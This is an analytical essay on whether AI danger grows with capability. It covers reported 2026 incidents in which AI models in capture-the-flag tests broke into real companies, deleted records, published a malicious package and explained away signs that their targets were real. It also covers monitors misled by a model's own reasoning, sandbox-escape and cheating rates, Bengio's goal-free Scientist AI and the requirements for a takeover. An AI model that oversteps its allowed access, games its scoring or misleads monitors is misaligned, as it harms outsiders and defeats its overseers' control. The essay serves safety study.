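The table shows a serious limit to this conclusion. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so any rare failure looks incoherent. Suppose an agent skillfully copies itself to an outside server in one run out of 100. By this measure, 99% of the error is variance, even though the agent follows a coherent plan in each of those runs. The study measures consistency between runs, while Soares's argument is about persistence within a single run. Longer tasks usually fail more often, which would tend to lower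 error-incoherence, so this arithmetic doesn't explain the trend with length on the software tasks.

In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near the model's horizon, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, only about 17% of the error in passing or failing comes from variance. This doesn't contradict the study, because the model may have failed the same task in a different way each time, but it does show how much the share of error from variance depends on what one counts as an outcome.

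Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their tasks had well-defined right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. With a badly specified objective, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. The robot arm that pulled at the air beside the drawer failed consistently, in all 20 runs. Averaging many attempts also removes variance but leaves bias, as the study confirmed with answers from o4-mini. Averaging is impractical for actions that nobody can undo, but companies have good reason to look for other ways to make agents steadier on long tasks. The models in the study are also from 2025, and models that finish a week's work must stay on task for much longer.

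### What competition rewards

A defender of the pessimistic argument can grant that task horizon, breadth and autonomy are separate, and argue that the market will lead developers to combine them anyway. Buyers want whole projects finished, so developers lengthen the task horizon. Serving many kinds of buyer with one model spreads the cost of training it, so they add breadth. Every question the AI asks takes up the client's time, so they add autonomy. The developer that supplies all three earns more, buys more computing power and trains the next model. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 that had passed. On this account, developers may be able to build safe combinations, but those who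 do will lose to competitors that supply all three.

The Remote Labor Index supports this account. Its score, which requires length, breadth and autonomy together, rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and general-purpose models have the highest scores. Competition can evidently raise all three together quickly.

But competition clearly raises some of the quantities that might drive danger and barely affects others. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the work, because developers can train on it, and METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Buyers may want good judgment, but their demand doesn't give developers a way to train it. Buyers also have little reason to reward an optimization horizon beyond the end of the project, or behavior far from what a competent professional would do. They pay for more search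 power only while the extra answers are worth the computing bill.

The competitive argument is most convincing for autonomy, because supervision takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI gets faster. Suppose a project takes a person nine hours of work and a supervisor one hour of review. Skipping the review saves 10% of the time. If an AI does the same work in 54 minutes, the review takes up more than half of the total time, and skipping it more than doubles the pace. Companies that have kept people in charge of their research so far have done so while human supervision took up a smaller share of the time than it would with faster AI.

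A link that depends on cost can change when costs change. Liability for damage, insurance premiums or a law that requires human review could make unsupervised work more expensive than supervised work, as safety rules did for flying with a single pilot. None of these would change what an AI can do in an hour. They would work only if they applied to every serious competitor, since a laboratory that skipped the review would pull ahead in the race Yudkowsky had in mind.

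## Cybersecurity tests in which models reached real systems

Some models already work for a day or more without anyone approving their steps. In 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had broken into other people's computers during tests the companies believed were sealed off. The best-documented are four cases Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9.

All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was misconfigured and had a live internet connection. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, because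 the tests measure what a model can do without them.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes what the models reached:

| Model | What it affected | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. | The company's system stopped responding |
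| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed a malicious package the model had published, and a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company, from which the model downloaded files | The model recognized that the company was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outsider's machine. The model changed its settings and read one person's personal information. | The model used up its token budget |

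Mythos 5 had put its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then looked for similar cases, and Meta and Google later confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

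Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had false information about their surroundings, and the newest stopped when it realized its target was real. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It now found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to risk harm for the sake of the task.

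### Access and autonomy

The open connection gave the models more access, but not more skill, knowledge or computing power for search. In a closed network, the same decisions would have harmed only imaginary companies, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened. This fits the claim behind the Scientist AI design that removing one ingredient of agency is enough, as long as it stays removed.

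Access can be hard to take away, however. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so their skill gained them access, as Yudkowsky expects. Mythos 5 reached the internet without exploiting such a flaw, then extended its own access until it was inside a database that nobody had meant it to see. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

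Autonomy was a separate cause, because the testers could have left the connection open and still had someone read each step before it ran. No one approved any of the roughly 1,880 actions in the Mythos 5 run. A supervisor would have helped most in the run with the early version of Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, identified the problem and tried to end the task, but the command failed. It tried seven more times. Anyone watching could have stopped it before it broke into an outsider's machine.

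Anthropic later tested whether its automatic checks would have caught the first three incidents. One check, used in its coding product, allows or denies each action in advance. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Another check, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. The model's statements that everything was simulated had misled the check. Approving each step is therefore weak protection if the reviewer relies on the AI's own account of its actions.

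### How the models treated the evidence

Mythos 5 could have mistaken real systems for simulated ones because it couldn't recognize the evidence that they were real, or because it saw that evidence and explained it away. To find out which, Anthropic took the results that the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence that way only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. The model was able to recognize the evidence, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the error.

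Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with small changes to what the model saw. The model's skill, breadth and autonomy stayed the same in these replays.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | Continued about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet | Never used its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
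| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23% of replays, mostly by just reading pages |
| Internal model | Permission to give up if the test was broken | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

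Opus 4.7, one of the two released models, recognized that the company was real but hardly ever considered whether it had permission to attack it. Mythos 5, the other, kept explaining away signs that its surroundings were real. At one point in the replays, stronger signs raised the share of cases in which it flagged the target as possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often.

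The models' beliefs are harder to establish. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity showed some signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic treats these signs as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

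By Soares's test, these models wanted the flag, because they kept looking for new routes when something blocked the old one. But the internal model gave up readily when it had permission to, so it was not committed to its target against the wishes of the people in charge. The scope reminder results give more reason for concern about long tasks, because the reminder's effect fell from 90% to 40% when it came three turns earlier, and these runs went on for more than a thousand actions.

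The internal model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, also turned out to be fragile. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 50% chance of having stopped after about 120 actions. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped.

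The score in these tests did not include harm to outsiders. There was no scorer error like the one in the robot arm example, because a flag is either right or wrong.

### The same skill with a different disposition

If biased reasoning and recklessness came from strength alone, a more capable model should show more of both. Anthropic tested eight of its models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted systems. In another, the model could not finish an ordinary programming job without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it.

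| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable of the models it compared, yet it never tried to leave the sandbox and did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. The two columns also rank the models differently, so a single number for disposition would be as misleading as a single number for strength. The exact rates mean little because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models that did severe harm also described their surroundings as at least partly fake, which was true in this test.

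Comparisons between models can't isolate disposition, because the models differ in many ways. Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer. In the first, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, the task is impossible and the model earns its reward only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the median score fell from 6 to 2. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same midpoint, scored 4.

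Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises of this kind and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because the company suspected that the exercises made models lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake and doubts that they caused much of the laziness. Better evidence has made the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff in this case seem smaller than the company first thought.

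The second experiment used a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models in the table carried it out. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 was one of the eight, so what the variant's training had rewarded most likely explains the difference.

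A defender of the pessimistic argument can reply that its danger premise already makes an exception for systems with the right goals. But Anthropic found no sign that the models in the incidents had any goal beyond their assigned task. The problem was that they would risk too much harm to complete it. The exception therefore has to cover how much harm a system will risk as well as its goals, and on this evidence developers can change that without making the system weaker.

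### Does cheating follow capability?

All these experiments come from one company and mostly concern its own models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models from several developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This resembles the recklessness in the incidents, but the stakes were much lower.

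The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios. They come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
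| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Among these models, cheating doesn't rise with capability. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models available. Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 5.5, yet they cheat equally often. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheats about an eighth as often as the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

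The strongest models may cheat less because their developers train harder against cheating, or because a capable model has less reason to cheat on a task it can do honestly. Lower cheating rates therefore don't show that capability itself prevents cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found evidence for the second explanation. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Training seemed to suppress cheating only while the models could still find honest solutions, so a low cheating rate on manageable tasks is weak evidence about impossible ones. The capture-the-flag runs went wrong in a similar way, since the models attacked outsiders after failing to get the flag from the intended target or losing contact with it.

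Cheating can also distort measures of capability. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models passed 41.5% of attempts at a set of cybersecurity tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Because raw scores on such a test include passes obtained by cheating, comparing them with cheating rates would partly compare cheating with itself. The strictest instructions against cheating cut it from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, although four models cheated more when told not to. A model's cheating rate thus depends on the wording of its instructions as well as on its disposition.

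An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid the scenario where the first model cheats if it knew about it, but it could not predict when the second model would cheat.

Tests of agents working alone may not predict how they behave in groups either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, though their skill was the same. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

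Another limit is that monitors may miss some cheating. AISI used an automated monitor in its own cybersecurity tests and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds for this reason. A more capable model may hide its cheating better, so a low measured rate could partly reflect concealment. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but it warns that future models may recognize tests and behave better in them.

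Finally, a cheating rate counts deleting a file and breaking into a company as one cheat each. The Decoder reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant. Suppose a developer cuts a model's cheating rate from 8% to 1%, but greater skill and wider access make each cheat 100 times as damaging. The expected harm per run is then 12.5 times as high.

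## Scientist AI and the proposal to keep knowledge but remove goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build AI without goals than build agents that cheat less often. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would know a great deal about the world without trying to change it. It would answer people's questions with probabilities.

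Such a system would have great breadth and could search hard for explanations, but it would have little autonomy or access and no goal-directedness. If someone built one and it transformed science, it would be a counterexample to the pessimistic argument.

### How it would answer a question

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, which are cause-and-effect explanations of the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory counts for more if it predicts the data well and for less if it takes longer to state. Each extra bit of length halves the weight it starts with. The answer to a question is then

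P(answer) = Σ (weight of theory) · P(answer if the theory is true)

Suppose two equally simple theories explain everything known about a new pesticide. One gives a 2% chance that it will kill bees, and the other gives 60%. Averaging the two gives 31%, which would worry a regulator. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the first would report 2%. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average across all of them.

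A language model learns what people write, but a Scientist AI should estimate what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes rewriting the training data. If a website says that a supplement cures colds, the data would record only that the website said so. Whether the supplement works would be an unknown that might help explain why someone wrote the claim.

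Suppose that one supplement in ten works and that websites praise 90% of those that work and 60% of those that don't. Given this praise for a supplement, the system should assign a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%, that it works. A model that imitated the websites would mostly repeat that the supplement works.

The same rewriting should keep human drives out of the system. A story in which someone fights to stay alive becomes evidence about people rather than a text to continue in the first person. The rewriting could also let the system go beyond what people know. Millidge pointed out that a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 imitates present-day guesses, but answering whether a theory is true doesn't require imitating anyone's guess.

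### Three properties of an agent

Bengio and colleagues identify three properties that make a system an agent, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.
- Access is the property that a person with locked-in syndrome lacks, however intelligent that person may be.
- Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program prefers winning to losing.

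They claim that an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. If they are right, a very high level of one property doesn't make up for the absence of another.

Intelligence, access and goals are not equally easy to keep out of an AI system. Removing intelligence takes away most of what makes the system useful. Removing access is easy, but a skilled system with a goal may get it back, as happened in the 2026 incidents. A system without goals would have no motive to acquire goals or access, although people could still give it either.

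The Scientist AI design both removes goal-directedness and restricts access, in case one protection fails. The system can only report probabilities, and each question has one correct probability given the data and the starting weights, so an ideal system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

The proposal's boldest claim is that more computing power would make the system safer. A real network only approximates the correct probabilities, but more computing power should bring it closer to them. Stronger optimization toward the right answer would therefore reduce the danger, whereas in the pessimistic argument danger rises with optimization strength. The claim depends on the training objective rewarding only the right answer, and on having enough data for that answer to reveal the danger.

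### Narrow agents and the Singapore scheme

Bengio and colleagues think developers might safely run agents with narrow knowledge, such as a self-driving car or a robot that tests drugs. Developers could train such a system on limited data, or use a general model to train it in a single subject, and let it act only within that subject. Risks would remain, including from several narrow agents working together, so Bengio and colleagues would add a Scientist AI to check proposed actions.

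A similar scheme comes from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 13 countries worked on priorities for AI safety research. The scheme rates systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence within their subject, and treats those high on all three as the hardest to control. The last row below applies it to Scientist AI.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence in its subject |
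|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| A future car that drives better than any person | High | Low | High |
| Scientist AI, as designed | Low | High | High |

The participants rate the car's risk of escaping control as negligible because the car lacks generality. Bengio and colleagues would reach the same conclusion, but they treat breadth as part of intelligence. In their terms, the car has a goal (the destination) and dangerous access (a heavy vehicle on a public road), but its intelligence covers only driving. The Singapore scheme gives breadth a separate rating, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

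The Singapore scheme has no rating for goals, so a general model that follows its instructions and one with a secret aim could get the same three ratings. Bengio and colleagues have no separate measure of how often a person approves the system's actions.

A narrow agent can also do harm even when the risk of losing control of it is negligible. A bad software update, for example, could make a million cars brake late on the same morning. How much protection narrowness gives depends on what the agent is skilled at. Skill at driving offers no obvious route to power, but an agent that could only hack might gain access to almost anything, and one that could only do AI research might build a successor with broad abilities.

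### Whether training can leave goals out

Training could produce goals that nobody intended. The 2026 paper's main defense against this is a rule called consequence-invariance, under which the effects of the system's answers must never influence which version of the system is selected during training.

Suppose a system predicts bank failures, and developers reward it when its published forecasts come true. A forecast that a bank will probably fail can start a run on the bank, so the system could learn to cause the failures it predicts. The rule forbids this feedback, as well as the subtler practice of keeping whichever copy of the system made the best forecasts after release. MONA cut the optimization horizon to a single step, whereas this rule removes the consequences of the system's answers from training.

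If a bank would fail when the system predicts failure and survive when it predicts survival, both forecasts would be accurate, so the rule alone doesn't settle which to publish. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the 2026 version of the proposal, separate code can also choose among such forecasts using written rules that people can inspect.

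Consequence-invariance stops training from rewarding harmful effects, but training might still produce a dangerous system by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

The comparison is among predictors that do equally well on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance, before training favors some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. A quantilizer's guarantee has the same form, with 1/q in place of C. A quantilizer's builders choose q, but nobody chooses C or has measured it.

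Almost no random network performs well, yet training finds ones that do, so showing that dangerous predictors are rare among random networks wouldn't show that training avoids them. Comparing only predictors of equal performance addresses this problem. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare even among equally accurate ones, because serious harm would require many false reassurances that are consistent with each other. They also argue that C is small, since nothing in training rewards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but the proof assumes their conclusions, so it can't confirm them.

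A hidden goal might also enter through the theories that a Scientist AI averages. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to state, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely at the start. They add that the agenda would probably make its predictions worse. This second point fails for theories like the one Cohen and colleagues described, which predicts nothing unusual until some new event occurs. Such a theory would keep only a tiny weight in the average, which matters little unless something searches for questions where that weight affects the answer.

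The network might also represent facts that it never puts into words. The 2026 design includes a component that writes out the reasons for an answer, and the predictor then assigns a probability to each reason. This would expose a hidden motive if the system could express it in words. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem isn't fully solved for anything the system can't express.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

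Even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent. A user could do this with a short program:

1. It asks the predictor what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal.
2. It carries out the answer.
3. It adds the result to the next question and starts again.

The predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the growing question serves as its memory. Even if every answer is an honest forecast, the combined system could behave much like the models in the 2026 incidents if the program asked what a skilled hacker would do next and carried out the answers on a live network.

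Bengio and colleagues concede that this can happen by design or by accident. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the chance that a question or answer will lead to harm and withhold the answer if the chance is too high. They add that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse, so laws and treaties would also be needed. The 2026 safety guarantee covers only the predictor, not agents that people build with it.

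The guardrail works only if whoever runs the system keeps it switched on. A company could enforce this on its own servers, but anyone who stole a copy of the system could remove the guardrail, so the safety of the design depends partly on ordinary security.

Building the agent from a predictor has the advantage that its goal is in a program people can read and change, whereas a goal that emerges from training is hard to find and remove. The wording of the program's questions to the predictor also matters. If a question is about what a determined agent would do, an accurate forecast may include resisting shutdown, because such an agent might resist. A question about which action is likely to bring about a result without harming anyone doesn't bring in another agent's motives in the same way.

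### Danger in the plan

The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, raises a different objection, which applies even if nobody builds an agent. It argues that the danger comes from searching for very effective plans, and that agents are just one way such plans do harm. It imagines a user asking a language model with no goals how to get a lot of paperclips. An effective answer is a program that keeps asking the model for better ideas and acts on them. If the user runs the program, it could do harm even though the model only answered a question.

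A plan can be dangerous even if it doesn't contain a program. If someone searches millions of plans for the one most likely to end malaria quickly, that plan may involve releasing an organism that also destroys crops. It would do the same damage even if the person carrying it out had the best intentions. On this view, removing the AI's goals leaves the main danger in place, because the user's request supplies a target and the search optimizes for it.

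A Scientist AI would let people ask whether a plan would cause harm separately from whether it would succeed. The plan in the essay is dangerous because nobody asked what else it would do. With a Scientist AI, people could ask for the probability that a promising plan would destroy crops or leave them unable to stop it. An honest predictor with enough data would give the right warning, since it would have no goal that depended on the plan.

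Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to consider every plausible reading of a safety rule and reject a plan that violates any of them. This closes loopholes but could make the system much less useful. If there were 20 plausible readings and each independently rejected 10% of harmless plans, only about 12% of harmless plans would pass.

Hard search also creates a problem that asking more questions can't fully solve. A guardrail that seldom errs will still approve some harmful plans if a search finds enough of them, just as a learned grader would pass some flawed proofs. It may also fail on exactly the plans that the search selects, as the drawer scorer did in the robot experiments. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing plans this way might resemble maximizing a reward, and that a goal that conflicts with the safety rules could push the search toward loopholes.

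The Scientist AI proposal would allow for errors by estimating the uncertainty in each probability and setting a stricter limit where that uncertainty is large. This helps if the system can tell when it is uncertain. The 2026 proof doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and such mistakes seem most likely in new, transformative plans.

The plan argument therefore shows that removing goals isn't enough when people search very hard. Goals still matter, though, because a printed plan can't notice that people have stopped following it and look for a way to make them continue. If the crops begin to die, people can abandon the plan, provided the damage is still reversible, but an agent committed to the plan might try to stop them.

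### Whether agents would win anyway

Bengio and colleagues expect companies and countries to favor agents, and compare the competition to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both sides risked disaster for an advantage. The measurements of long paid work support this expectation, since competition raised task length, breadth and autonomy together. A company with a safe predictor may lose to one whose agents do the whole job.

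Leaving decisions to people slows some fields more than others. If a laboratory experiment takes three weeks and a scientist spends a day deciding whether to run it, removing the scientist saves about 5% of the time. If a software experiment and the decision to run it each take an hour, removing the person doubles the pace. When an AI defends a network against attacks that last seconds, there may be no time to ask anyone. A predictor could therefore compete well in biology but poorly in cybersecurity or AI research, the field where faster progress might matter most.

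Bengio and colleagues reply that only coordination between countries can solve the problem of competition. Safe tools would make an agreement easier to reach, because countries would give up less by signing it. If developers build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could still check the agents' actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other software allows the patch only if the estimated risks fall below set limits. Independent checks would back up the predictor in case it is wrong.

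To do this job, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Developers of Scientist AI would therefore have to keep pace with the companies they hope to restrain, and each of those companies would need a reason to pay for the checks.

### What a takeover would take

The claim about the three properties concerns loss of control. The most extreme form of loss of control is a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people that people can't win back. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report adds strategic awareness to the two properties already described, advanced capability and agentic planning. Strategic awareness means that the system's plans draw on an accurate picture of what it would gain from having power. A Scientist AI would need such a picture to predict wars or elections, but it would have no plans of its own that used it.

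Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* breaks the requirements down further. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a Scientist AI that only answers questions.

| What the AI needs | Related quantity | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to make plans and carry them out | Skill, autonomy and access | Can assess plans but can't carry them out |
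| Enough consistency to finish a plan | Task horizon | Starts afresh with each question |
| A search that includes plans for taking power | Search power and breadth | Could assess such plans if someone asked |
| A concern for outcomes that reaches far enough ahead | Goal-directedness | None, if training works |
| An expected gain from trying | Goals, skill and access | Nothing to gain |

Capability and goals interact because of the last requirement. Suppose an AI values success in a takeover at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 60. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the AI is so capable that it would almost certainly succeed, it might try even if it values cooperation at 95. A strong reluctance to harm people could still stop it, because it would then count the attempt itself as bad. Limited access lowers the chance of success, and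 goals that people can easily satisfy raise the value of cooperation.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions several steps in the usual argument that AI will take over in the 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Grace points out that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Businesses have reasons to want systems that pursue tasks, but those reasons may not produce the single-minded maximizers that the argument assumes. An AI might also care only about the near future, in which case it would gain little from slowly accumulating power. These points support the view that a takeover requires a particular kind of goal, and that an AI skilled at long tasks won't necessarily have that kind of goal.

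Grace also doubts that intelligence gives as much power as people suppose. Humans dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge and work in large groups, and a genius without a society would achieve little. People using AI tools that aren't agents might also keep up with AI agents. Corporations are already more capable than any individual and pursue goals that differ from society's, yet they haven't taken over the world.

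The point about groups is weaker for AI. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI can make many copies of itself, which can exchange information much faster than people do. The thousands of agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof worked this way, though people directed them. The comparison with corporations is also imperfect, because a corporation depends on employees who can refuse orders or report crimes, and a group of identical AI copies may contain none that would. Still, Grace's argument makes it harder to infer a takeover from intelligence alone. An AI would need a way to turn its ability into money, machines or influence before people stopped it.

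Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add persistence and weak safeguards to the list of capability, autonomy, access and strategic competence. Safeguards are part of the world around the AI, so the same system might be able to take over one society but not another. They also warn that no single list fits every route to catastrophe, because people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Even a Scientist AI with no goals would be dangerous if it accurately answered questions about engineered viruses for someone who wanted to cause harm.

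### What exists in late 2026

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The article, published in November, describes a system still under construction. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core components. LawZero does not appear to have published results from a working Scientist AI.

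LawZero has published mostly theory. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety proof as a new mathematical framework. The paper with the proof gives requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished method. As of 2025, researchers had tested the proposed way of sampling theories only on short theories about particular subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

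LawZero's research page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. Because some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This is relevant to whether safety tests can be trusted, but the experiment doesn't test whether a predictor can stay free of goals.

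Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails that give reasons for their risk estimates. These guardrails may come first and would be easier to build, but they would keep whatever human drives the models had already learned to imitate. The stronger safety claims apply only to a system trained from scratch on the rewritten data.

### Whether it could be transformative

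The best case for a transformative Scientist AI is in research. It would propose theories, suggest experiments to tell them apart, and update its theories when people reported the results. The value of an experiment is the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely:

| Chance of a positive result under theory A | Under theory B | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
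| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

The system could recommend the third experiment without preferring either theory. It would still need limits, because choosing experiments for the information they would provide is a form of optimization. The search might select an experiment that interferes with the measurements or harms its subjects. Bengio and colleagues would exclude experiments that involve interference from those the system may consider and have a guardrail check the rest.

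AlphaFold has no goals in the world and no autonomy, yet its predictions have contributed a great deal to biology. A Scientist AI would make predictions in many more subjects and could explain them. In medicine, scientists already run the experiments, so better theories could bring large gains even if people made every decision. The theories would still have to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, and the system could shorten testing only by helping people choose better candidates to test.

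A Scientist AI would transform less of the economy than an AI with goals. A client who wants a finished animation has little use for the probability that a given animation would be good, unless other software makes the animation. Adding that software brings back autonomy and perhaps goals. A predictor also would not do what Yudkowsky wants the first powerful AI to do, which is to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. It could show governments how likely a disaster is, but they would have to act on the forecast themselves.
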